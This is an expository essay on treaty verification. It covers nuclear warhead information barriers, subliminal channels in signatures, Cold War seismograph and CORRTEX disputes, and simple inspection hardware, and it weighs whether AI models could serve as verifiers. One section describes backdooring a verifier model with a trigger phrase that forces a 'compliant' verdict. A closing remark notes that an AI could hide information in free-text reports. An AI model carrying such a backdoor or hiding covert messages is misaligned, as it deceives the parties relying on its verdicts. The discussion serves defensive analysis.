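# Capability and inspectability in AI systems used for treaty verification

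## What a treaty verifier must prove to two rivals

United Nations bodies define treaty verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a state is complying with an agreement. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) adopts this definition for agreements about AI. Much of the practical experience comes from the nuclear field, where *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, while in arms control, states check each other against limits they have both accepted. Arms control verification relies more on instruments, because the parties are rivals and what the instruments measure is often secret.

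Suppose two nuclear powers agree to dismantle some of their warheads. Existing limits are easier to check, since inspectors can count the large missiles and aircraft that carry the weapons. A limit on warheads themselves needs something else. The host, meaning the state under inspection, brings out a sealed container and declares that it holds a warhead. The inspector, meaning the state doing the checking, worries that it holds a dummy and that the real weapon is in a bunker somewhere. The inspector may not open the container, because the design of the warhead is a closely held secret. So the two sides put a device next to it, with radiation detectors, some electronics and two lights: green for a warhead, red for anything else. The device is the verifier, the instrument, program or AI model that turns evidence into a verdict on compliance. (The word needs care. Many computing papers call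 the inspecting party the verifier and the host the prover.)

The two sides have different reasons to distrust this device. The host fears that it will store or transmit its radiation measurements, from which a physicist could work out facts about the weapon's design. The inspector fears that the green light will come on no matter what is in the container. Philippe, Barak and Glaser's *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* sets out the standard terms for what each side needs. Certification assures the host that the device reveals nothing beyond what the parties agreed, and authentication assures the inspector that the device works as designed and reports genuine results. The usual design is an information barrier, which processes the secret measurements internally and shows only an agreed result. For example, it might compare the mass of plutonium with a threshold and display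 "above" or "below" without showing the mass itself.

According to Philippe and colleagues, project teams usually conclude that the host will build the measuring device, which makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely hard. The host could have planted a hidden switch in the hardware or software, and the inspector cannot take the device home to look for one, because by then it has handled secrets. They propose that the inspector instead supply a device that can output only pass or fail. The host takes custody of it, measures the declared items in the inspector's presence, and locks in the results without disclosing them. The host then keeps the device, may test it to destruction, and releases the results once satisfied that it was not rigged. A dishonest inspector could still have built a device whose sequence of passes and fails reveals something else about the weapon.

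### Missed violations and false alarms

A verifier can miss a violation, showing a green light when the container holds a dummy, or raise a false alarm, showing a red light when the warhead is real.

The harm from a missed violation depends on its size and duration. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Mittelsteadt quotes, wanted verification good enough to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of it. By that standard, a hidden arsenal matters a great deal, though one hidden warhead among thousands may not.

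A false alarm leads the inspector to accuse a state that has kept its word, and the state can clear itself only by revealing more of what it wanted to hide. If it refuses, it looks guilty. After a few such episodes, nobody takes the alarms seriously. Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025. If a yes-or-no device had settled each of them, with a false alarm in 1 percent of honest cases, it would have produced about 30 false accusations that year.

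Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and engineers can't determine where it should be set. In early 1963 seismographs could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to seven on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers were political judgements, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative*. Each weighed how much doubt a government should accept against the opportunities for spying that inspections create. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

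### What must work, and who might cheat

The green light is meaningful only if certain parts of the device work correctly. Computer security specialists call these parts the trusted computing base. In the warhead device, they include the detector, the amplifier, the processor, the program, the tool that translated the program into machine code, and the wiring to the lights. A fault in any of them can reverse the verdict.

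The obvious response is to use fewer such parts and make each one easy to examine. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) lists design principles for doing this, including simplicity, minimal functionality, fully inspectable components, and documentation good enough for an independent party to build a copy. The paper has separate lists for the host's purposes and the inspector's, and they are almost the same. Neither side may put a "black box" into the design, meaning any mechanical, electrical or procedural element that the other side does not fully understand.

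How closely the inspector has to look depends on what kind of cheater the host might be. Cryptographers long worked with two types of adversary. A semi-honest party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may do anything at all. Protection against semi-honest parties takes little computation but is weak, and protection against malicious parties for a long time took too much computation to be practical. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell added an intermediate type, the covert adversary, which cheats only when it expects not to be caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where being caught has serious consequences.

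Under their definition, a protocol has deterrence factor ε if the honest side detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. The probability is conditional on an attempt, since a party that cheats one time in a hundred cannot be caught more often than that. One way to get a high ε is to have one party prepare two copies of a scrambled program, while the other opens one at random to check it and uses the copy that is left. A party that has rigged one copy gets caught half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of them opened, it is 9/10. MacArthur and colleagues propose something similar for whole instruments, where the host certifies several and the inspector picks at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle.

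Whether 9/10 is enough depends on the host's gain from a successful cheat, G, and its loss from exposure, L. The host gains on average by cheating when (1 − ε)G is greater than εL, which at ε = 9/10 means G is more than nine times L. That seems unlikely for a few extra warheads. Daley raises a harder case, in which a large enough lead in frontier AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage. A state that believed this might accept a very high chance of exposure, and the covert model would then describe it badly.

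### Two cryptographic tools

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string or work back from the string to an unknown file. A host can use this to commit to a record without showing it. The host adds a long random number to the record, publishes the hash of the two together, and later discloses the record and the number. The inspector recomputes the hash and, if it matches, knows that the record has not changed. Without the random number, an inspector could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one fits. Mittelsteadt suggests hashing a weapon system's approved software, so that inspectors can tell later whether anyone has altered it. A matching hash is no evidence that the original record was true.

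A zero-knowledge proof convinces the inspector that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe and colleagues give an example with radiographs, the images that X-rays or neutrons make on film. The host wants to show that 25 items are identical to a reference warhead, and prepares 26 films, each already exposed with a negative of the warhead and sealed in an envelope. The inspector decides at random which film goes behind which item. Exposing a genuine item adds a positive image to the negative, and the film comes out flat grey, which the inspector could have predicted without measuring anything. To hide one fake, a host must include a film made to match it. The chance that the inspector pairs the two is 1 in 26, so the fraud fails about 96 percent of the time. When the fraud fails, a residual image appears and reveals something about the design.

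Such proofs have two basic properties. Soundness means that a false claim will rarely pass, which limits missed violations. Completeness means that an honest host with a true claim will succeed, which limits false alarms.

### Why a large AI model is different

A large AI model is essentially a list of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, and a much shorter program that multiplies and adds. The program converts an input, such as a page of computer logs, into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces an answer. Training sets the weights, starting from random values. It runs the model on an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough adjustments the model answers well, but because no engineer chose the weights, no documentation explains why a given weight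 has the value it has.

A host could hand over every weight and the inspector would still not know what the model will do. Mittelsteadt writes that machine learning produces software that "not even the most talented engineers, let alone inspectors, can decipher". That is too strong for some small models, but nobody can read through a large model's weights and list the inputs on which it will go wrong. A model is opaque if people can read every weight but cannot predict its behaviour from them. An opaque model fails the Los Alamos test for black boxes even when nothing about it is secret, because the test requires understanding as well as access. Whoever trained the model could also have hidden a switch in it without adding a component, by including thousands of training examples that pair a certain phrase in the logs with the answer "compliant". The resulting weights would look like any others.

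A large AI model that reads code and logs might be able to check rules that are too broad for a threshold and two lights. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules that would require states to test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, stop developing a model whose risks they cannot manage, or restrict models specialised for military use. Checking any of these rules means identifying which models, data and code a data centre used and then running tests on them, which a power meter cannot do.

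The capability that makes an instrument more useful also makes it harder to certify and authenticate. Neither side can completely examine a model that answers broad questions, as both can with an instrument that answers a narrow question fixed in advance. Each gain in capability also tends to enlarge what must be trusted, since the trusted computing base now includes the weights, the training data, the people who ran the training and the chips the model runs on. The host's problem grows too, because broad questions require broad access, and Daley warns that better AI analysis improves both the detection of violations and the inference of unrelated secrets.

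### Present practice and the possible ways out

No known treaty relies on a large AI model to judge compliance. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a January 2025 workshop, comes closest to setting a rule on this. It concluded that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". The agency still depends heavily on people and fairly simple equipment. In 2025, according to Xinhua, it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

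AI already helps sort the evidence. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the relevant moments in surveillance video for Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate. Over six months, it cut the number of events for manual review from 700 to 11. The centre says the inspectors keep full control of the outcome, but if the tool drops an event that mattered, they may never look at it. The tool is therefore part of the trusted computing base for missed violations, even though it delivers no verdict.

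The closest thing to an exception is a proposal Donald Trump made to the United Nations in September 2025. He said the United States would lead a campaign to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention and would develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to help do so. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, treats the announcement as an opening for supporters of the convention. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* noted that it seemed to end more than two decades of American opposition to verification machinery for that treaty. No such system is in force, and António Guterres told member states on 7 December 2026 that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The 2026 review conference of the nuclear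 Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take up the link between AI and nuclear weapons either, according to Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). Panda argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have always been political, and expects the same for AI.

There are several technical ways out of the tension:

- The parties can keep the verifier simple, or use a model small enough for people to read or to prove theorems about.
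- They can rely on black-box validation, which judges a verifier only by its answers on cases whose true answer is known.
- Model auditing looks for hidden aims or faults in the model, through behavioural tests, access to its internals, or both.
- The model can produce a certificate, extra output that lets a small program, the checker, confirm the answer without trusting whatever produced it.
- Each side can repeat the computation on its own machines. In bit-exact re-execution the second run must give exactly the same bits as the first. A cryptographic proof that the computation ran as stated can serve the same purpose.
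- The parties can divide the work, so that a capable model searches and suggests while simple trusted parts decide.

All of these leave a specification gap, the difference between what a treaty means and the formal statement that someone checks. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule limiting the number of operations a developer may use to train a model. A verifier might confirm compliance perfectly, and the model might still be as dangerous as the ones the negotiators had in mind.

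## Cold War disputes over inspection equipment supplied by the other side

The device with two lights is a simplified example. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for much of the Cold War over real instruments, most often seismographs, because many of the rules they wanted to check concerned underground nuclear tests.

### The sealed seismographs of 1962 and 1963

A small underground test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to police a test ban and accepted only one way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground first moves down at some stations. This method works badly if the host country runs the stations. Richards and Zavales (1996), in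 *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, report the Western objection that the host could switch a few wires to reverse the recording and make an explosion look like an earthquake.

Foreign staff at the stations would have dealt with the wires, but the Soviet Union objected that inspections would help American espionage. At the 1962 London meeting of Pugwash, a series of disarmament conferences, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a compromise in which automatic recording stations would stand sealed and unattended on the host's soil. The stations were nicknamed "black boxes" because they were sealed. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), published by the Federation of American Scientists in its *F.A.S. Newsletter*, described them as large underground vaults that staff of an international commission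 would open only on their visits.

That November, the Soviet government took up the idea, hoping it would replace both the foreign-supervised stations and on-site inspections. A few weeks later it suggested three sites and agreed that international personnel could help install the equipment.

The Western governments were interested but would not give up inspections. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, explained why in Parliament on 22 November (Hansard, 1962). He said it would take a very large number of boxes to make a real difference. Servicing and replacing them would also take many people, which partly defeats the purpose of an unattended station. He also raised the "quite difficult problem" of spoofing, meaning interference with the instruments. A month later, the minister Joseph Godber responded to the offer of three boxes in a written reply (Hansard, 1962). He said they could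 help but could not identify every event, so some on-site inspection would still be necessary.

Figures disclosed in Congress in March 1963 support Godber. About 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 occurred in the Soviet Union each year. National detection systems could definitely identify 20 of them, would give some sign of an earthquake for another 75, and would leave 75 unexplained. Officials estimated that the boxes would improve identification by 15 to 60 percent. If that meant the boxes would have explained 15 to 60 percent of the 75 unexplained events, between 30 and 64 events a year would still have looked suspicious.

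The two sides never settled how to stop the spoofing. The three Soviet sites were in earthquake-prone parts of Soviet Asia, while the Americans wanted at least seven, some of them in western Russia. When private talks ended on 31 January 1963, the sides were still at seven sites against three. They were also at seven against three on annual inspections, which makes the record easy to misread. The treaty of that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and had no verification provisions. Over the next thirty years the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground.

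Western caution rested partly on overestimates. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the correct number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the end of the 1960s seismology had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the global network proposed for this.

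### Data that nobody can forge and the host can read

A good seal would have protected the instrument in the vault but not its readings, which had to cross ground the host controlled to leave the country.

Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. According to Sandia's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*, the laboratory fielded an unattended seismic station in less than 18 months in the late 1970s, while talks on further test limits were under way. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how engineers protected such sensors by fitting them in a steel tube, lowering it into a drill hole and filling the hole with concrete. The seismometers would record the vibrations from any attempt to dig the tube out.

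The inspector wants to be sure that a reading came from the seismic station and that nobody has changed it. The station can add to each reading some text that the inspector expects, then encrypt the whole message with a secret key. If the host alters the message without knowing the key, the expected text comes out garbled and the inspector rejects it. But the host cannot read the messages that the foreign instrument sends from its soil, so it cannot tell whether they contain seismic data or something else the instrument has picked up.

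The host needs authentication without secrecy, meaning that it can read every message the station sends but cannot forge one. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes two ways of arranging this. The first uses an ordinary cipher, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. The host could forge messages if it had the key in advance, so it gets the key just after each transmission. Until then it must take the contents on trust, and a long message may already have leaked a lot. The second uses a pair of keys. The station encrypts with a secret key, and the host holds another key that can only decrypt. The host can then read each message before passing it on, but still cannot forge one.

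In Simmons's example, each message is a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros. A host that sends a made-up 64-bit string will succeed only if the string decrypts to something ending in 16 zeros, which has a 1 in 2¹⁶ (1 in 65,536) chance of happening.

Simmons found that the station could still send hidden information under this scheme. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys, and the cipher's designers have arranged that a message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text under the host's key. The host decrypts the message, sees a true reading and 16 zeros, and is satisfied. The inspector also decrypts it, then encrypts the reading again with each of the two keys to find out which one the station used. The first key stands for 0 and the second for 1, so the message carries an extra bit across the border without the host's knowledge.

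Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Detecting it can be as hard as breaking the cipher. The channel also weakens the inspector's protection against forgery, because twice as many encrypted strings now count as genuine. A forger's chance of success rises from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 32,768.

Digital signatures turned out to have much more room. A signature is a number attached to a readable message, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key should be able to produce. In the scheme of Taher Elgamal, the signer picks a new random number *r* for each message *m* and computes *x* = *w^r* (mod *p*), where *p* is a large prime and *w* a public constant. The signer then solves

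*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

for *y*, where *u* is the private key. The signature is the pair *x* and *y*. Nobody checking it can tell whether *r* was really random, so the signer can put a secret message in its place. An accomplice who knows *u* recovers it as (*m* − *ux*)/*y*, with the division done modulo *p* − 1. The hidden message can be as long as the open one.

For a short message, the accomplice doesn't need to know the private key. As Anderson explains for a related scheme, the Digital Signature Algorithm, the device can try one random number after another until ten agreed bits of the signature have the required values. This takes about a thousand tries on average, which a computer can do quickly.

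Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, traces the discovery of these channels to a case in 1978, during the SALT II negotiations on long-range nuclear forces. The United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. In Anderson's version, trucks would have shuffled 100 missiles around the field, and a Soviet sensor package in each silo would have sent Moscow one signed bit, "missile" or "no missile", through an American monitoring facility. Ten more hidden bits would have been enough to identify the silo, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A Soviet first strike would then have needed to hit 100 silos instead of 1,000.

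ScienceBlogs (2018), retelling an earlier version of Simmons's story, adds that the Soviet side was to build the cryptographic module and that experts had approved the protocol before it reached Sandia. The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the protocol, thought the attack would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. The United States eventually dropped the whole plan because it cost too much, not because of the flaw.

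Some of the background is uncertain. Simmons was writing about twenty years later, partly from notes he no longer understood, and a reader of the blog objected that SALT II did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have been thinking of the MX, a newer missile, but the cryptography is the same in either case.

Anderson's remedy is to use a signature scheme that involves no random number, such as RSA. If each message has exactly one valid signature, the device can't hide information in its choice of signature. The host must still check that the scheme is what the inspector says it is, which the host with the two-key cipher failed to do. An AI model that reports its findings in free text could hide far more information, because it can word the same true answer in many ways.

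The Sandia designers also had to stop a government from disowning an embarrassing message by claiming that the official in charge of the key had defected and forged it. They had the sensor package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held them. To guard against hidden functions in the equipment, they proposed that one side build several devices and the other dismantle a sample. Aumann and Lindell later analysed the same approach for scrambled programs.

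By 1988 Simmons considered the problem solved. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposes chaining two or more authentication channels together, so that each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. No party keeps any of the data secret from the others, and a forgery would go unnoticed only if all the parties colluded. However, Simmons assumes a working data acquisition system and deals only with tampering with the data, so his scheme would also authenticate false readings from a sensor built to produce them.

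The approach has lasted within that limit. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and according to Sandia's *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, a station must authenticate its data to be certified.

### Measuring a test that nobody denied

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismographs around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size, so the dispute was about its yield.

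Seismologists measured the amplitude of the waves, turned it into a magnitude *M*, and worked back to the yield *q* with a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction.

The Americans had derived the constants *A* and *B* from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The waves lose much less strength under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb appears larger there. The correction is supposed to allow for this difference. The error can be large. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test that the United States conducted on an Alaskan island in 1965.

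*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the US government applied the formula to Soviet tests. In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary, but recommended one about half as big as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. This reduced the risk of missing a violation but led to false alarms. From 1981 to 1990 the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Yet with the best estimate of the correction, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected from explosions of 150 kilotons or less.

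US officials also misread the uncertainty. They described their method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and the same chance of measuring above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not know which way the error would go. Defense Department witnesses nevertheless told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300.

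President Reagan asked for a different instrument, CORRTEX, an electrical cable that technicians lowered into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortened gave the yield. The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Using it on Soviet tests meant bringing American equipment and crews onto the Soviet test site.

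Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismology could have measured yields as well as CORRTEX. If three kinds of seismic wave each give an independent estimate accurate to within a factor of two, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. Calibrating the Soviet site with explosions of known yield would have removed much of the remaining error. With CORRTEX, a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb could shift the result by about 50 kilotons. CORRTEX was also useless against secret tests, because someone has to drill a hole for it before the explosion.

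Van der Vink and Paine think some officials liked this last defect because work on CORRTEX took time away from work on a complete ban. Neither man was neutral. One worked for a university consortium that was setting up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and the other for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had arranged for its own stations around the Soviet test site. But Frank Gaffney, who opposed a test ban and had just left the Defense Department, said much the same in 1988.

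In 1988 the two governments tested the equipment in the Joint Verification Experiments, with one explosion in Nevada and one at the Soviet site. Several dozen Soviet scientists watched the Americans measure the Nevada explosion. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX measured its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been a violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismographs, which the Americans had called unreliable, had measured the planned 140 kilotons.

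If 140 kilotons was right, the highest CORRTEX figure was about 16 percent too high, which was well within the cable's advertised accuracy of a factor of 1.3. A state that tests right up to a limit will sometimes get readings above it with any instrument, and both governments had just seen this happen to the side that had been making the accusations.

The Soviet Union caused few problems as host. Its weapons scientists were receptive to on-site measurement, and a Soviet official later told Paine that the policy had been "not to offend" Washington while other arms talks were going on. The supplier was sometimes more difficult. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then Washington had tightened its technology export controls because of the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, and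 it decided that it could not send the seismograph. In 1988 the Reagan administration told Congress that stations on Soviet soil "would serve no practical purpose", and also complained that there was too little data to support the claims for seismology.

In February 1990, the government's annual report on Soviet compliance no longer described the violations as "likely". New verification protocols settled the dispute, and the Senate unanimously consented to ratification that September.

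### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Panda and James McKeon use it as their example of extremely intrusive verification. American inspectors lived outside the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, where the Soviet Union still assembled the SS-25. The SS-25's range was too long for the treaty to cover it, but one of its stages closely resembled a stage of the banned SS-20, and the missiles left the plant in closed canisters.

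The United States supplied an X-ray scanner called CargoScan to see what was in the canisters. The Soviet worry was understandable, because an X-ray image of a legal missile can show much more than that it is not an SS-20. In March 1990, when the scanner was new, the two sides argued over how the inspectors would operate it, and the Soviets sent missiles out of the plant without letting inspectors scan them. Negotiators then worked out the procedures, and scanning went ahead.

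CargoScan had no information barrier. The inspectors looked at an image, so protecting Soviet secrets depended on rules about what they could look at and when. Designers of later warhead instruments tried to build that protection into the machine.

### Were the real obstacles political?

Panda and McKeon acknowledge that the available technology has limited nuclear verification, but they argue that domestic and international politics have limited it more. They warn people working on AI verification that even the best technical work may fail when people try to turn it into a diplomatic agreement and lasting institutions.

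The threshold treaty is the best example of a dispute that a better seismograph would not have resolved. The government's own scientists had accepted by 1977 that a correction was needed, but the accusations went on for more than a decade. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the institutions responsible for judging whether a test limit was verifiable themselves opposed further limits.

The dispute over the black boxes was partly political and partly technical. Richards and Zavales doubt that President Kennedy could have won the two-thirds Senate vote he needed for a complete ban, even if Khrushchev had agreed to the number of inspections the Americans wanted. But the 75 unexplained earthquakes a year reflected a real limit on what anyone could measure in 1963. At Votkinsk, the two governments quarreled over the machine but settled the dispute because both wanted to keep the treaty.

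Simmons's discovery fits Panda and McKeon's argument much less well. The experts had approved the silo protocol. If both governments had wanted an agreement badly enough, the United States would have installed Soviet modules that could report the position of every missile it was trying to hide, and more political goodwill would only have got them installed sooner. Panda and McKeon are probably right about why most agreements stall. Their argument is less useful once two governments have agreed on an unsound instrument, and that danger grows when neither side can fully examine the instrument.

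## Warhead inspection devices built to be simple

In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission ran a programme called Cloudgap to find out whether inspectors could confirm a warhead's destruction by watching it, detecting radiation or assaying the material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes the 1969 conclusion that even the least intrusive version would have revealed many classified details. From the late 1980s, laboratories worked instead on devices that would measure such details without revealing them to inspectors.

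Most of these devices detect gamma rays. Each radioactive isotope emits them at characteristic energies, and a spectrum is a count of how many arrive at each energy. A warhead's spectrum depends on its isotopes, their mass and their arrangement, so it can identify the weapon but also reveals part of the design.

### Attributes and templates

In the attribute method, the device measures a few properties of an item and compares each one with an agreed threshold. An American system from 2000 tested six properties. The item had to contain plutonium, the plutonium had to weigh more than 500 grams, and its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be less than 1 to 10. The plutonium also had to be metal rather than oxide, date from before 1997, and sit symmetrically in the container.

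The weakness is that both sides have to agree on the thresholds, so the thresholds can't be secret. The United States chose 500 grams because it openly acknowledges that every plutonium core in its arsenal weighs at least that much. A host with heavier cores could put 600 grams in the container, pass the mass test and keep the rest. A threshold close to the true mass would stop this but would also reveal that mass. *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) adds that weapon designs vary so much that any range wide enough for all of them will also admit objects that are not weapons.

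In the template method, the device compares the item with a stored measurement of a reference warhead. The correct values stay inside the device, so nobody has to negotiate them, and the device can require a very close match. Template devices can also use cheaper, less precise detectors and finish in minutes instead of hours.

But if the host supplies a dummy as the reference warhead for a template, every matching dummy will pass. Kane and colleagues suggest measuring weapons as they come off deployment, since a state presumably has working warheads on at least some of its missiles. The parties must then store the template for years in a form that the inspector can't read and the host can't change.

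### How the devices became complicated

Brookhaven National Laboratory built one of the first information barriers around 1990 and called it CIVET, for Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a single custom circuit board with four removable memory cards and no operating system. One card held the program, and another, supplied by the inspector, held a check code for every word of the agreed program. The board compared each word with its code before running it and stopped at the first mismatch. The other two cards held the template and the working memory.

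Russian weapons experts who studied CIVET's design liked the simple hardware, the documentation and the lack of an operating system. But they also found that Brookhaven had prepared the program with Microsoft compilers and a commercial software package, and that no description of either was available. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*, CIVET was later used to check real warheads and components in US government exercises.

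The six-attribute system was much bigger, with four computers to collect the data and a fifth to combine them. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that American scientists showed it to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000, using the plutonium core of a real weapon. They first measured two unclassified plutonium samples with the results in full view, then the core behind the information barrier. The Russians then chose one of the two samples for a second measurement behind the barrier.

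Russian visitors to American demonstrations in this period were not convinced. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, recalls one of them saying the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED connected to a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*.

*Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) lists several ways a host could trigger a hidden switch in an inspection device: a radio signal, the time between two button presses, the bar code on a canister, or the canister's weight. Tests with known samples will not expose the switch unless the trigger happens to be present during the test. A machine that can sense whether it is in open or secret mode could also give correct results only in open mode. Geelhood and colleagues concluded that inspectors generally cannot authenticate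 an operating system, and they called Windows and MS-DOS "very undesirable". They wrote that if the inspector can't establish that the machine can be trusted, it would be cheaper to believe what the host says about the canister.

The next version of the American system nevertheless ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, compare the main devices:

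| Device | Processor | Clock speed | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186 | 6–25 MHz | custom, no operating system |
| Six-attribute system | Intel 386 and 486 | 25 and 66 MHz | DOS, Windows |
| Its successor | x86, with an 8-bit chip for the barrier | 12 MHz (barrier) | Windows XP, custom code for the barrier |
| TRIS, later version | AMD 586 | 133 MHz | DOS |
| UK–Norway | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | custom |
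| IBX | Xilinx Zynq | 866 MHz | Linux |
| IBX II | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | custom, plus the Apple IIe's built-in program |

TRIS, the Trusted Radiation Identification System of Sandia National Laboratories, is the best-known template device. It descends from equipment that the Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used since 1994 to identify plutonium cores in closed containers. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) point out in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that its template consists of only 16 numbers. Yet the machine that compares these numbers has two DOS computers, a "red" one for the secret data and a "black" one for interacting with the user.

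The United States, Russia and the IAEA proposed the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to put surplus weapons material under international inspection. Smith's *AVNG* reports that all three worked on the initial design of an attribute system called AVNG, which the United States paid for and a Russian weapons institute built. It tested for the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kilograms and the same isotope ratio that the American system tested for. The initiative ended in 2002. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* records that Russian and American specialists saw the system work in the closed city of Sarov in June 2009.

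The United Kingdom and Norway started again in 2007. They wanted a "robust, simple and relatively inexpensive" information barrier, according to a working paper for the 2010 NPT Review Conference. The UK government explained that the team began with cobalt-60 as a stand-in because Norway has no nuclear weapons and could not properly learn about British ones. A second prototype measured plutonium isotopes. The team used an 8-bit processor and published the circuit diagrams and software. Even so, Glaser counts the result among the designs that became too complex. He told Princeton Engineering that "someone will add a bell and a whistle here or there" and that in the end nobody understands the whole device.

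His own group's first attempt, the IBX of 2015, was no better. It needed few parts because it used a modern circuit board, but that board had the fastest processor in the table and a partly secret design.

### Twelve numbers on an Apple IIe

For their second attempt, IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran early home computers and arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and rebuilt it from individual transistors, so it may be the best understood microprocessor.

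Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for using a 1970s processor. It has so little computing power that a hidden program would be very hard to fit in. And nobody making processors at that time could have planned to sabotage a warhead detector that did not yet exist.

A gamma ray strikes a crystal of sodium iodide and causes a flash of light, which the detector turns into a voltage pulse. The more energy the ray has, the higher the pulse. A custom card in an Apple IIe captures the pulse's height and converts it into a channel number from 0 to 255, and the computer adds one to the count for that channel. The measurement stops at a total of 262,144 counts, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate of 2,000 per second.

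Voltages drift, so the device also has to calibrate itself. Welding rods containing thorium surround the crystal and produce a peak at a known energy. The program finds this peak and rescales the spectrum so that the peak lands in channel 226. It then merges the channels into twelve broad energy bins and compares them with the template:

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*

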